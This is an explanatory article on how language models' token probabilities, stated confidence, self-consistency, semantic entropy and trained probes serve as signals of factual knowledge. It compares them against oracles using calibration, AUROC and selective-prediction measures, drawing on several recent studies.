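# Language models' output confidence as a signal of factual knowledge, compared with an oracle

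## What confidence measures and what an oracle checks

Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Anyone who runs the model can record these probabilities and use them, with little extra effort, to estimate whether its answer to a factual question is right. If nearly all the probability is on one name, the fact probably appeared often in the training text, and if it is spread over ten names, the fact probably did not. Researchers also estimate what a model knows in ways that take more effort. They ask the question again, ask the model about its own answer, or train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on how far the simple estimate falls short of an oracle, which is a reference with access to something a deployed system lacks, usually the truth.

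*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "What is the active ingredient in Tylenol?" as an illustration. Suppose a model answers "Acetaminophen" in three tokens, "Acet", "amin" and "ophen", with probabilities 0.80, 0.98 and 0.99 (all probabilities here are made up). At the first position, "Par", the start of "Paracetamol", has probability 0.12, "Ib" for ibuprofen has 0.05 and "Asp" for aspirin has 0.03. The dataset's reference answer is "acetaminophen", so a grader marks the reply correct.

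### Three meanings of knowing

In the narrowest sense, the model knew the ingredient because its answer is right. Benchmarks count knowledge this way, and a single reference string is enough to check it. But this method also counts lucky guesses, so a model that picks at random between acetaminophen and ibuprofen would be credited with knowing the ingredient half the time.

In a stricter sense, a model knows a fact if it answers reliably, giving the right answer in nearly all of many samples and still giving it when the question is reworded as "Which drug does Tylenol contain?" Knowledge in this sense is a matter of degree. In a looser sense, a model knows a fact if its parameters store it, even if ordinary questions don't elicit it. Researchers can test for this only indirectly.

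A model can know a fact in one of these three senses but not in another. Suppose it answers a question correctly in six samples out of ten, but the user sees one of the four wrong answers. The model has the fact stored, but it only partly knows it in the strict sense, which requires reliably correct answers, and doesn't know it in the narrow sense, which requires the answer shown to be correct. Token probabilities describe what the model would produce if it ran again, so they bear most directly on reliability. They bear on correctness only to the extent that the answer the model tends to repeat is true.

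### The signals and their cost

The t-th token of the answer has probability pₜ, given the question and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, which in the example is 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.78. Products shrink as answers get longer, so most work uses the length-normalised log-probability ℓ = (1/T) Σ ln pₜ, where T is the number of tokens. In the example, ℓ is −0.084. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompts that get models to decline when unsure, converts ℓ back into a probability with exp(ℓ), the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives 0.92. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) passes ℓ through a fixed S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−(2ℓ+3)), which would give 0.94.

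The same three tokens have a "confidence" of 0.78, 0.92 or 0.94, depending on the formula. The last two formulas always rank answers in the same order, since both increase with ℓ. None of the three values is the probability that the answer is right.

| Signal | How to compute it | Extra cost once the model has answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | (1/T) Σ ln pₜ | None |
| Top-two margin | Probability of the best token minus that of the runner-up, at the first answer token | None |
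| Token entropy | −Σ p ln p over the vocabulary at that position | None |
| Stated confidence | The model writes a number, with its answer or in a second turn | A few tokens, or a short call |
| P(True) | Show the model its answer, ask if it is correct, and compute p(true) / (p(true) + p(false)) | A short call |
| P(IK), for "I know" | Before any answer, ask if the model knows it, and compute p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) | A short call |
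| Self-consistency | Share of N sampled answers that agree with the main one | N further answers, or N − 1 if the first counts |

For the Tylenol answer, the margin is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68, and the entropy at the first token is 0.69 nats, almost exactly that of a fair coin flip. Entropy is low when the probability is concentrated on one token and high when it is spread over many, so unlike the other scores, it falls as confidence rises.

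The mean log-probability, the margin and the token entropy are confidence scores computed from the same pass that produces the answer, so they need no extra model call, labels or training. Stated confidence doesn't need these either when the model gives it along with the answer, but asking for it changes the prompt and may change the answer.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tests whether open models follow a stated rule about when to answer. Moon puts the P(True) question in a fresh chat with two lettered options, and averages over both orders of the options so that a preference for one letter cancels out. Moon also warns that neither P(True) nor P(IK) is a probability of being correct until someone recalibrates it on labelled questions. Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced P(IK) in 2022, computed it with an extra output layer that they trained on labelled answers.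 Moon and Nguyen use only a prompt. Nguyen's asks "Are you confident you can answer this question correctly?" and compares the probabilities of YES and NO.

Nguyen timed two confidence signals on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A yes/no self-assessment took 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. The mean log-probability took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds, all of it spent writing the answer, so it adds no time when the system was going to answer anyway. But a system that uses log-probability to decide whether to look something up must first generate a closed-book answer, which draws only on the model's own parameters.

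Self-consistency varies most in how much compute it takes, because researchers choose the number of samples. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with 20. Nguyen used two, one at temperature 0 and one at 0.7 (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens), and measured how many words the two samples shared. A weak result from two samples is therefore little evidence against the method with 20.

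### Who can read the probabilities

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and compute its token probabilities, but access to these probabilities has become an obstacle with commercial models. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the request for log-probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so those two models provide no token probabilities.

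Even when OpenAI's API returns token probabilities, it may not return enough of them to calculate every confidence measure. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, found that models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 gave the probability of the emitted token, but that requests for two or more alternatives often ended in a server error. The mean log-probability can be calculated from the emitted tokens alone, but a margin or an entropy also requires the probabilities of alternatives.

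Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets developers call Claude with OpenAI's software. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and leaves that field empty in the response. It also returns only one answer per request, so measuring self-consistency requires a separate call for each sample.

Google seems to have withdrawn access to log-probabilities in its newest Gemini models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced them for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. Later, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API*, users reported that requests for them had begun to fail on the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a reply said that the change was intended and that the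 3.X models no longer return the values. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but the error messages support it. DeepSeek's position is less clear. Its *Thinking Mode* lists the settings that have no effect while its models reason, and log-probabilities are not on the list.

Zong and colleagues could test token probabilities on Llama 3 8B, an open model, but not on GPT-5 mini or Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. This limit is probably one reason so much of the evidence on confidence from token probabilities comes from small open models.

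For models that reason before they answer, access to token probabilities would not be enough to measure confidence. By the time such a model answers "Acetaminophen", its reasoning usually contains the word already, so the answer tokens get probabilities near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. The equivalent of a direct answer's probability is a sum over every possible chain of reasoning, Σ p(reasoning) × p(answer given reasoning). Estimating this sum requires repeated sampling, which takes more compute than reading the probabilities of a single answer.

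### Why the probability of an answer is informative

Token probabilities get their meaning from the way developers train the model. In pretraining the model predicts the next token in a vast body of text, and each prediction costs it −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after a certain kind of context a token follows in a fraction q of cases. A model that gives it probability p then pays on average

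−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the stated probability p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero when p equals the true frequency q. The expected loss is lowest at that point, and overstating or understating the frequency increases it. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule.

When an obscure person's birthday appears only once in the training text, a model that failed to store it minimizes loss by spreading probability over the whole calendar, while a model that stored it does so by concentrating probability on that date. A peaked distribution therefore reflects a stored fact, and a flat one reflects general expectations about what such answers look like.

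The loss, however, rewards a match with text, and this favours truth only because people mostly write true things about familiar subjects. Later training further weakens the link between confidence and truth. Moon compared training stages of four open model families on multiple-choice questions, with overconfidence defined as the mean probability of the chosen option minus the accuracy. Overconfidence was 9.3 percentage points higher after preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the replies that raters prefer, than after the supervised fine-tuning before it.

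Even a well-trained model can appear less certain than it is when its probability is split between different wordings of one answer. In the Tylenol example, the top answer has a probability of 0.80, and "Paracetamol", another name for the same drug, has 0.12. If the first token determines the answer, the model puts 0.92 on the right drug, and combining the two names cuts the entropy from 0.69 to 0.33 nats. A method called semantic entropy applies this idea more generally, with extra computation, by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups.

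Grouping by meaning does not help when a question has several different correct answers. Wang and colleagues compare the Tylenol question with one that asks for an over-the-counter headache drug. For each question, 18 of 20 samples are correct. All 18 name acetaminophen for the Tylenol question, so its self-consistency is 0.9. For the headache question, six name acetaminophen and twelve name ibuprofen, so acetaminophen gets 0.3 even though it is correct.

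To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues built MACE, a set of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each, and tested 15 existing confidence methods on it. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one correct answer to 61.7% on those with six, as expected when more answers count, but its confidence fell. Self-consistency, which relies on repeated sampling, fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. Scores that don't require repeated sampling fell less. A score based on the answer's token probabilities went from 77.6% to 71.0%, and P(True) went from 79.2% to 75.4%. The drop in self-consistency was larger in the 70-billion-parameter Llama (15.4 points) than in the 8-billion-parameter one (5.6 points). Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model has more correct answers to alternate between.

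Their remedy is to add up the sequence probabilities of the sampled answers, whereas the usual methods use only the most probable one. In their tests, this beat the existing methods on mixed sets of questions. The sum has a weakness in principle, though, because it is the same whether two answers with probability 0.45 each are both correct or only one is.

The hardest errors to catch are those repeated in the training text. If most of what people wrote on a subject contains the same mistake, the model must give that mistake a high probability to achieve low loss. Its samples will then agree with one another, the margin will be wide, and P(True) will be computed with the same parameters that produced the error, so the output probabilities can look the same for a popular falsehood as for a well-known fact.

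### Calibration and ranking

How good a confidence score is depends on its use. If readers treat it as a probability, it should be calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be correct. If the score is used to rank answers from safe to doubtful, only the order matters. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ordering gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect order gives 1.

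A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated but only mediocre at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, giving half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.3. Both figures are accurate, since 45 of the first 50 answers are right and 15 of the other 50 are right. Overall, 60 answers are right and 40 are wrong. Computing the AUROC involves pairing each right answer with each wrong one, which makes 2,400 pairs.

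- In 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs the right answer has 0.9 and the wrong one 0.3, so the order is correct.
- In 45 × 5 + 15 × 35 = 750 pairs the two scores are equal, and each pair counts half, for 375.
- In 15 × 5 = 75 pairs the wrong answer has the higher score, and these count nothing.

The AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.8125. It falls short of 1 because of the ties and the 75 inverted pairs, and changing the two numbers can't raise it as long as their order stays the same.

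Two other common measures are the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. ECE groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. The Brier score is the mean of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Unlike ECE, it also penalises confidence scores that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. The table applies all three measures to the same 100 answers under different confidence scores.

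| Score given to the answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3, as above | 0.81 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.52 for the better half, 0.51 for the other | 0.81 | 0.295 | 0.244 |
| 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, a constant confidence of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Now suppose a well-calibrated score gives some answers 0.9 and others 0.3. Replacing these values with 0.52 and 0.51 keeps the ranking but makes the calibration poor. Recalibration can fix this by fitting a curve from scores to observed accuracy, which maps 0.52 back to 0.9 and 0.51 back to 0.3. The ranking stays the same as long as the curve always rises. Recalibration requires labelled questions, but poor calibration is still easier to fix than poor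 ranking.

Stated confidence can far exceed accuracy. On the single-answer questions in MACE, Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence averaged 94.8%, but its accuracy was 48.0%. ECE is at least the gap between mean confidence and overall accuracy, so here it is at least 0.468 however the bins are drawn. On six-answer questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 92.3% and its accuracy was 61.7%. Zong and colleagues also found that Llama 3 8B's token probabilities were better calibrated than the confidence it stated in response to their prompt.

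### Kinds of oracle

The last row of the table is an oracle, whose scores come from the reference answers. Researchers use the word for several references built from different information, and that information determines how much a comparison with one of them can prove. (Interpretability research uses "activation oracle" for something different, a model trained to describe another model's internal states.) Headroom is the amount by which an oracle beats a baseline, so it means little unless the baseline is named. In AUROC, the table's oracle has a headroom of 0.19 over the two-level score and 0.50 over the constant.

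A correctness oracle, by definition, separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. If it can decline questions, its accuracy at a given coverage (the share of questions it answers) depends only on the model's overall accuracy. Experiments use a grader in place of the oracle, and graders make mistakes. Moon checked several graders against labels from blind human rating, with a second rating by an AI model. The main grader, a 30-billion-parameter language model, agreed with those labels on 97.1% of 240 randomly drawn replies. A rule-based grader, which searches for accepted names and phrases of abstention, agreed on 83.8%, and using it instead of the language model changed the verdict on two of Moon's hypotheses. Nguyen found that two AI judges disagreed on 13% of 100 answers.

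Grading errors limit how high any signal can score. If half the answers are right and a grader mislabels 3% of the right answers and 3% of the wrong ones, a signal that tracked the truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.97 against that grader's labels. If the grader mislabeled 13% of each, the AUROC would be 0.87. Some of the gap between a confidence signal's measured AUROC and 1.0 therefore comes from errors in the labels.

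With a different oracle, the model answers the same question many times, in several wordings, and its score is the share of answers that are correct. This measures reliability, the strict sense of knowing. The procedure resembles self-consistency, but it compares the answers with the truth rather than only with each other. A model that always repeats the same false answer has a self-consistency of 1 but scores 0 with this oracle.

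The two groups above show how misleading a perfect AUROC can be as a target. Suppose that the model answers every question in the first group correctly in 90% of its samples, and every question in the second in 30%. The repeating oracle then gives scores of exactly 0.9 and 0.3, and its AUROC is 0.81. The gap between this and the correctness oracle's AUROC of 1 is due to chance in which answer is sampled, which no estimate of how well the model knows the question can predict. A score for the particular answer can close part of the gap, because an unusual answer tends to have a lower probability than the model's usual one.

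An outcome oracle gives the result of every action open to the system, such as answering directly or retrieving a document first. Suppose that of 100 questions, a model gets 50 right directly, another 20 only after retrieval, and 30 neither way. A system with a correctness oracle retrieves whenever the direct answer is wrong, so it gets 70 right with 50 lookups. A system with an outcome oracle gets the same 70 right with only 20 lookups, because it can skip the 30 questions where retrieval would fail. The decision to retrieve therefore depends on whether retrieval would help, as well as on whether the model can answer directly.

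Some comparisons use a weaker reference than an oracle, an estimator trained on labels that the ordinary method lacks. Its performance is not an upper bound for confidence measured without those labels. Nguyen trained a classifier on 1,000 labelled questions to predict, from a numerical representation of the question, whether a small model would answer correctly. On MMLU-Pro, the ten-option multiple-choice test that also supplied the training questions, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.644 to 0.676 across three models, compared with 0.650 to 0.714 for the mean log-probability. The log-probability performed clearly better on one model and about the same on the other two.

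On TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, the classifier fell to between 0.512 and 0.564, while the log-probability rose to between 0.717 and 0.828. The classifier had learned which regions of one test were hard, which did not help on a test with different regions. It was a simplified version of a published system and took only the question as input, so its failure does not show whether estimators that use the model's hidden states would also fail.

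## Declining to answer when confidence is low

The simplest way to use a confidence score is to set a threshold, give the answer if the score reaches it, and decline otherwise. Researchers call this selective prediction. Lowering the threshold raises coverage, the share of questions the system answers, but usually lowers accuracy on those questions.

The right threshold depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, a study of the confidence that models state in their replies, give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

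p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. In the earlier two-group example, a model gets 45 of the 50 questions in its confident group right and 15 of the 50 in the other. Answering only the confident group earns 45 − 3 × 5 = 30 points, and answering everything earns 60 − 3 × 40 = −60. A correctness oracle would answer the 60 questions that the model gets right and earn 60.

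### The perfect-ordering bound

Suppose a model's overall accuracy on N questions is a, and the system answers a share c of them. It gives cN answers, and at most aN of these can be right, because the model has no more right answers than that. Accuracy on the answered questions is therefore at most a/c, and it can't exceed 1. A correctness oracle reaches this limit by accepting every right answer before any wrong one, so its accuracy is

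- 1 when c ≤ a,
- a/c when c > a.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) study how far real systems fall below this limit, the perfect-ordering upper bound.

In the two-group example, the overall accuracy a is 0.6. At coverage 0.8, a system that follows confidence answers all 50 questions in the better group and 30 in the other. It gets 45 + 9 = 54 right, an accuracy of 54/80 = 0.675. The oracle accepts all 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 60/80 = 0.75.

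| Coverage | Accuracy using confidence | Accuracy of the oracle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.675 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The average gap over all coverages is the excess area under the risk–coverage curve, or E-AURC. It is 0 for the oracle and 0.099 for confidence in this example. A random ordering has accuracy a at every coverage, and the area under the oracle's accuracy–coverage curve is a − a ln a, so random ordering has an E-AURC of −a ln a. Here that is 0.306, so confidence closes about two thirds of the gap between random ordering and the oracle. Because the E-AURC of random ordering depends on accuracy, two models can have different E-AURCs even if their confidence scores rank answers equally well.

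### Where the gap comes from

Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of terms, each with a different cause. The table applies their terms to factual questions.

| Term | What it would be for factual questions | Could a better knowledge estimator reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the data | Ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers | No |
| Limits of the model | Facts the model never stored | No, but a larger model could |
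| Ranking error | Confident mistakes scored above hesitant right answers | Yes |
| Finite-sample error | Too few labelled questions to set the threshold or measure accuracy; shrinks as 1/√n | No, but more labels could |
| Imperfect training and changed conditions | Test questions unlike the ones used to build the system | Partly, if the estimator still works on the new questions |

The paper's inequality can fail as written. For two labels 0 and 1, its "limits of the model" term is the average distance between the chance that the classifier is right and the chance that the label is 1. These chances are identical whenever the classifier predicts 1, so the term is zero for a classifier that always does. Suppose such a classifier is used on inputs where the label is 1 only 30% of the time. At coverage 0.3, the oracle's accuracy is 1 and the classifier's is 0.3, so the gap is 0.7, but the inequality's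 terms add up to only 0.3. The inequality holds if the term instead measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible accuracy. But then it shows only that the gap is at most the error rate on answered questions plus the ranking error, so the decomposition is more useful for naming the causes of the gap than for measuring them.

Most of the experiments use image classifiers. Rabanser and Papernot varied the noise and model capacity on synthetic data, and compared a small network with two larger ones on photographs. More noise and smaller models both widened the gap. Rabanser and Papernot then kept the networks fixed and compared ways of scoring confidence. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed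 the gap most.

The theory predicts this, since recalibration with a rising curve accepts the same answers at any given coverage. But temperature scaling can change the order of answers by confidence when there are three or more options. In one example, two inputs have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 at temperature 1, and 0.411 and 0.428 at temperature 3. Such swaps are rare because they require closely matched scores.

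Rabanser and Papernot also tested two sizes of the language model Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the first answer token as the confidence score. Going from 4 to 12 billion parameters reduced E-AURC from 0.114 to 0.091 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and from 0.107 to 0.082 on MMLU, which covers many subjects. They conclude that greater capacity narrows the gap to the oracle. But accuracy also rose, from 56.2% to 68.9% on ARC-Challenge and from 59.6% to 74.5% on MMLU, which lowers the E-AURC of even a random ordering. As a share of that random value, E-AURC was 35% for both models on ARC-Challenge, and 35% for the smaller model and 37% for the larger on MMLU. The larger model's confidence therefore doesn't seem to have ranked its answers any better.

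They also compared the easiest quarter of MMLU questions, where the smaller model's E-AURC was 0.018, with the noisiest quarter, where it was 0.316. They attribute the difference to noise. But they chose the quarters by how well people and language models agreed, which also depends on how hard a question is.

### Information that only the oracle has

A correctness oracle requires enough information to judge the answer, which usually includes the right answer itself. A real system with that information would give the right answer instead of declining. One can therefore object that no estimator could fully close the gap and that the oracle is an unfair standard.

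The two-group example shows that the objection is correct in principle. The true chance of being right is again 0.9 in one group and 0.3 in the other. If nothing distinguishes the questions within a group, the ranking error is zero, but the gap at coverage 0.8 is still 0.075.

Rabanser and Papernot claim in their proof that if the average chance of being right is a, then at least a fraction a of the inputs must have a chance of exactly 1. This is false in the example, where the average is 0.6 and no question has a chance of 1. The claim is true only if every chance is either 0 or 1. The bound still holds, because it can be proved by counting right answers, but a ranking by chance of being right may not be able to reach it.

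The same problem affects their proposed diagnostic, which trains a second network to predict a classifier's errors from its internal features. If the second network can't beat the classifier's own confidence, they conclude that the classifier is close to the oracle. The second network added almost nothing on CIFAR-10, a simple set of photographs, but improved considerably on ordinary confidence on two harder sets. An improvement proves that the features contain unused information, but without one, there may still be information that the network failed to find. In the two-group example, any such network would fail to improve on the classifier's confidence, and the gap would remain.

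Still, the objection doesn't show that the gap can't be closed in practice. Most factual questions have a fixed answer, and a model that always chooses its most probable token gives the same reply every time, so that reply is either right or wrong. A 0.3 chance of being correct then describes a group of questions that the estimator can't tell apart, and more information might split the group. Some of this information is available from the model, such as whether it gives the same name when sampled again, but the rest is outside it. If a model never stored a person's birthday and guesses one, nothing in its parameters shows whether the guess is correct. An estimator could find out only by looking the date up, in which case the system could answer with that date instead.

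How much of the gap between confidence and the oracle can be closed is therefore an empirical question. If another estimator does better than confidence, the part that can't be closed is at most the gap left between that estimator and the oracle.

### Semantic entropy and a correctness probe

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compared several estimators on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions based on research abstracts) and MedicalQA (multiple-choice medical exam questions made open-ended). Each model gave one answer to each question at a low temperature, and an AI judge marked it right or wrong.

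The confidence score they get without extra compute is the answer's mean negative log-likelihood, which is the length-normalised log-probability ℓ with its sign reversed. Because it is normalised, a penalty for long answers can't explain a poor result. Averaging can still dilute the signal from the few tokens that carry the fact, and they didn't test the margin or entropy at the first answer token.

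Computing semantic entropy required ten more answers, sampled at temperature 1. A small language model checked whether the answers in each pair implied each other and grouped those that did. The semantic entropy is −Σ q ln q, where q is the share of the ten answers in each group. If nine answers are "acetaminophen" or "paracetamol", two names for Tylenol's active ingredient, and one is "ibuprofen", the entropy is 0.33 nats. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0, even if they are false.

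The correctness probe is a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states just before it starts to answer and predicts whether the answer will be right. It needs no extra samples, but Phillips and colleagues trained it on 700 labelled questions from each source. Lower values in the table are better. The random values are calculated from −a ln a, and the others come from Phillips and colleagues' tests.

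| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Random order | Likelihood | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 0.285 | 0.194 | 0.045 | 0.087 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 4B | 52.3% | 0.339 | 0.259 | 0.094 | 0.066 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 0.326 | 0.323 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| TriviaQA | Ministral 8B | 71.5% | 0.240 | 0.091 | 0.066 | 0.099 |
| BioASQ | Llama 3.2 3B | 48.3% | 0.351 | 0.244 | 0.163 | 0.237 |
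| BioASQ | Qwen3 4B | 40.4% | 0.366 | 0.251 | 0.210 | 0.201 |
| BioASQ | Gemma 3 4B | 36.4% | 0.368 | 0.274 | 0.152 | 0.162 |
| BioASQ | Ministral 8B | 50.3% | 0.346 | 0.212 | 0.132 | 0.146 |
| MedicalQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0% | 0.333 | 0.225 | 0.210 | 0.242 |
| MedicalQA | Qwen3 4B | 23.3% | 0.339 | 0.280 | 0.248 | 0.249 |
| MedicalQA | Gemma 3 4B | 17.3% | 0.304 | 0.245 | 0.208 | 0.152 |
| MedicalQA | Ministral 8B | 23.3% | 0.339 | 0.289 | 0.161 | 0.303 |

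For Llama on TriviaQA, using semantic entropy instead of likelihood reduced E-AURC, which measures the gap to the oracle, from 0.194 to 0.045. This closed about three quarters of the gap, and a better estimator might close some or all of the rest. For Ministral, the best single method only reduced E-AURC from 0.091 to 0.066.

The possible gain depends heavily on how well likelihood, which takes no extra computation, already works as a confidence score. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.504 for Gemma, which is no better than chance, and 0.783 for Ministral. Ministral is the largest of the four models, and its score falls within the range that Nguyen found for models of similar size. The three smaller models all scored lower.

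On biomedical questions, the order of the methods changes. For Llama, the probe is barely better than likelihood on BioASQ and worse on MedicalQA, where semantic entropy also loses most of its lead. Phillips and colleagues attribute the probe's weakness on MedicalQA to low accuracy, which makes a correctness probe harder to calibrate. At 22% accuracy, the model answers only about 154 of 700 training questions correctly, compared with about 449 on TriviaQA. Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma has the lowest accuracy of all on MedicalQA and its probe is the best of the three methods there.

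Chance may account for some of the changes. Each test set has only 150 questions, and the three E-AURCs for Llama on MedicalQA differ by less than their bootstrap standard deviations (a measure of sampling error) of 0.034 to 0.037. The overall decline in semantic entropy's performance is clearer. Its average E-AURC over the four models rises from 0.094 on TriviaQA to 0.164 on BioASQ and 0.206 on MedicalQA, probably because models more often repeat the same wrong answer on specialist subjects, and semantic entropy can't detect repeated errors.

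Phillips and colleagues saw this failure most clearly in Qwen on TriviaQA, where many answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of 0. A threshold can't separate tied answers, which limits how safe a system can become. If 60 questions have zero entropy and the model gets 12 of them wrong, even the strictest threshold leaves an expected error rate of 20%. The probe often gave a higher risk to the wrong answers among Qwen's tied answers, so combining its score with semantic entropy worked better than using either alone, with an E-AURC of 0.046. For Llama on TriviaQA, the combination scored 0.055, slightly worse than semantic entropy alone.

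The paper's claim that these gains require no computation beyond a single pass of the model holds when the probe is combined with likelihood, but semantic entropy still requires generating ten more answers and using a model to compare them.

### Confidence about relational facts

Free-form answers make it hard to separate what a model knows from how it words things. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) avoid this problem in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* by using a closed list of candidate answers. For each of 7,731 facts, such as where a person died, they compute the probability a model assigns to a full statement containing each candidate ("Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", "Balach Marri died in Iran") and rescale these probabilities to sum to 1. They test 21 models that predict the next token and 8 older-style models that fill in blanks.

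The probability of the top candidate was usually too high. For Gemma 7B, it differed from accuracy by an average of 0.077 across equally filled bins. Using the margin over the runner-up as the confidence measure reduced this difference to 0.046, but the Brier score hardly changed (0.133 and 0.134), so the better-calibrated measure didn't separate right from wrong answers any better.

Averaging over five paraphrases of each statement reduced the calibration error to 0.042 and the Brier score to 0.083. The comparison with the single-statement scores isn't quite fair, because the two sets of scores apply to partly different answers. When the paraphrases led to different answers, Kissling and colleagues kept the answer with the lowest confidence.

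They also used the averaged score to decide which questions to decline. With a threshold of 0.1, Gemma 7B's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points while it declined fewer than 30% of the questions. By the perfect-ordering bound, declining 30% can raise accuracy by at most 30 points, whatever the starting accuracy, so the score achieved at least about half of the possible gain.

Computing these scores with a single statement template requires a separate calculation for each of up to 60 candidates, and using the paraphrases multiplies the number of calculations by five. The method also needs a list of candidates, which users asking ordinary questions don't supply.

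### Telling the model the scoring rule

In the systems above, a program outside the model applies the threshold. A developer can also state a scoring rule in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed a rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, t points for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so that a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t.

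Moon tested this rule on 12 training stages of four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. A stricter threshold should never lead to fewer refusals, but raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. The models seem to have responded much more to the explicit option to abstain than to the value of t.

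To test whether the models were following the rule but misjudging their chances of being right, Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, to P(True) after recalibrating it on labelled questions. The table shows the average score minus the score a model would get by declining every question.

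| Threshold t | Model decides, with the "I abstain" line | Threshold on recalibrated P(True) | Correctness oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The outside threshold achieved 39% of the oracle's gain at t = 0.5, about 10% at 0.75, and almost none at 0.9. Strict thresholds are hard to meet because they require a group of answers that are nearly all right, and P(True) picked out few such answers.

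Recalibration can't improve a ranking, but it made a large difference here because a fixed threshold works only if the confidence scores are calibrated as well as ranked correctly. With raw P(True) and t = 0.75, the score was 0.650, below the 0.75 for declining everything. The correction did not always carry over to new questions. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the score at t = 0.75 again fell below the score for declining everything.

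Larger commercial models have similar problems. According to Moon's summary of earlier work, four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues declined more often as the confidence threshold t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than if they had declined every question. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% sure.

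Wu and colleagues tested the stated confidence of twelve models, including GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They averaged the points from their scoring rule over all values of t between 0 and 1. A right answer with stated confidence s scores s, and a wrong one scores s + ln(1 − s), so a wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 3.6 points.

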